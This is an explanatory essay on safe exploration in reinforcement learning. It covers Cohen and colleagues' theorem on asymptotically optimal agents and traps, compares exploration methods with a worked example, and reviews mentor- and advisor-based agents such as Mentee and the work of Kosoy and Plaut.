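Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program, though a person or an autopilot would have to lose many abilities before meeting this definition. The theorem therefore shows only that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually destroys itself if it remains able to, not that every asymptotically optimal agent comes to harm.

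#### Preparing for every computable world

A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the paper, objected that the theorem covers agents that must do well even if the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that people are "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. For example, slowing down dangerous areas of science would give up knowledge for safety.

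The objection does limit the theorem. The proof requires the agent to prepare for a world where the next blindfolded step leads to heaven, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out such worlds. But ruling out strange worlds isn't always enough. In Kosoy's example there are only two possible worlds, and the agent still can't guarantee good results in both.

Another commenter looked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful, such as doing as well as the best policy too simple to have the right answer built in. If the best policy overall took 1,000 symbols to describe, the agent might have to match only 100-symbol policies. The commenter didn't find a satisfactory version.

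### Exploring for a reason

An agent takes an exploration step regardless of what it believes about the danger. Other methods use those beliefs to choose trials, but they differ greatly in how they handle a possible trap.

Suppose a familiar action always earns 0.5. The agent thinks that an untried action has a 10% chance of leading to a reward of 1 forever and a 90% chance of leading to a trap with no reward. The agent can only find out which by trying the action.

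| Method | Rule | What the agent does | Chance of ending in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Follow the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting what a trial would teach | Never tries the action | 0 |
| Optimism | Act as if the most favourable plausible hypothesis were true | Tries it at once | 90% |
| Thompson sampling | Draw a hypothesis at random from one's beliefs and act as if it were true | Tries it eventually, probably within seven draws | 90% |

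#### Value of information

The value of information is how much the agent expects learning a trial's result to improve its later choices. An agent that correctly accounts for this value is called Bayes-optimal. In the example, trying the action has an expected value of 0.1 and avoiding it has a value of 0.5, so the agent avoids it.

The result would be different if a failed trial cost only one round. Suppose the agent could return to the familiar action afterwards, and has a discount factor of 0.99. A trial would then be worth

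0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (0.99 · 0.5) ≈ 0.55,

which is more than 0.5. The agent would try the action if it had about a 1% chance of success, but with a trap, it needs a chance above 50%. An exploration step doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Like Rothschild's seller, such an agent can miss good results even when there is no danger. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after that. With their prior and a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action in the first round raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another trial then isn't worth the lost reward, so the agent never finds out if the action starts giving rewards in round 200.

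In the discussion of his post, Cohen added that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The dogmatic prior, for example, makes the agent expect a bad outcome whenever it departs from its habit. So Bayes-optimality alone doesn't ensure a sensible balance between learning and safety.

#### Optimism

An optimistic agent overestimates the value of actions it knows little about. This works well if it can recover from bad outcomes, because each trial either yields a high reward or lowers an estimate that was too high. If the action leads into a trap, a single trial may do permanent harm, and the agent may have no chance to use the corrected estimate.

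Whether an agent explores depends on which hypotheses it counts as plausible. An agent that ignored every hypothesis with a probability below 20% would not take the untried action in the example. But it would also pass up a safe action with a 10% chance of success, which would be well worth trying.

#### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampler draws the favourable hypothesis with probability 10%, and tries the action when it does. Until then it learns nothing about the action, so the probability stays at 10%. The chance that it hasn't tried the action after k draws is 0.9^k, which is below one half after seven draws and approaches zero as k grows. Unlike a constant exploration step, Thompson sampling gradually abandons actions that trials show to be bad, but this doesn't help if the first trial is fatal.

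Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if the agent acts on each drawn hypothesis for longer and longer periods, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to it. The theorem also applies to BayesExp and Inq, two agents that explore when they expect to gain a lot of information. While exploring, they follow the policy they expect to yield the most information, however dangerous it is.

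People use Thompson sampling despite this because a Bayes-optimal policy is usually far too hard to compute. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* gave the example of a finite set of Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. Thompson sampling takes polynomial time in this case, and the commenter thought, but wasn't completely sure, that finding the Bayes-optimal policy takes longer.

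### Asking a mentor

An agent can also let someone who knows the dangers do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it explores and otherwise acts on its own beliefs. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability that it does so falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much as its mentor would, as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead.

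They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, and more than BayesExp, Inq and a Thompson sampler, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration, so Mentee could still walk into a trap it wrongly believed was safe.

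A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions, which Cohen and colleagues think is better if the mentor can recognise the danger in time. But a person may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and may not recognise it when an agent begins it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also requires only that the mentor know a safe action, not that they recognise every dangerous one. Its agent penalises novelty and maximises expected value almost all the time. Mentors step in less and less often, and the paper proves how quickly the agent's performance converges.

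#### Learning from what the advisor does

Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent that can delegate an action to an advisor and watch what happens. The bound holds when the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but before taking an action itself, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent delegates to the advisor instead. In the example with two worlds, the agent can't rule out that a is fatal or that b is, so it delegates. If the advisor takes a, the agent can discard the world in which a is fatal, so a single delegation is enough and the agent hasn't had to try anything dangerous.

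Kosoy shows that if an agent plans about H rounds ahead, its total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and its typical number of delegations at most in proportion to H^(1/4). The proof assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The bounds also grow roughly in proportion to N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so they are weak for an agent with a very broad prior.

The second condition on the advisor is a form of the support requirement from statistics. The advisor's policy takes the place of the behaviour policy, and both bounds get worse as ε shrinks. If the advisor never crosses the street either, the robot can't learn from them that crossing is safe. Kosoy also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the agent or the advisor takes it. This may be false if the environment contains a predictor that responds to its predictions about the agent.

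#### Catastrophe as a product

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let each round's payoff be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. A small constant risk lowers the average payoff only slightly, but the product still falls towards zero. They therefore require the total shortfall, not just the average, to approach zero.

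The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do. To use an answer in a different situation, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x and takes the action the mentor recommended in situation x′, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

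Even so, an agent that asks its mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations are random points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 100 times has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. If L is 1, each wrong guess causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of surviving is about four in a million, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

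The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm usually tries to imitate the mentor, but it asks for help if the mentor hasn't chosen the action it is considering in any sufficiently similar situation. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero.

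In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but then acts independently, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, every later round counts as a loss. They bound both regret and the number of questions by roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

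For a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this is about 32,000 if n is 1. If n is 10, it is about 530,000, so the agent may ask for help in more than half of all rounds. The method also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, so in effect the agent must recognise every unfamiliar situation. This agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor.

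#### Without a mentor

A mentor isn't always available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting when a single action might do irreparable damage. Plaut and colleagues suggest future research on whether an agent might also learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.

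Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break the child's arm but won't kill them. By the time children have to look after themselves, they should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.
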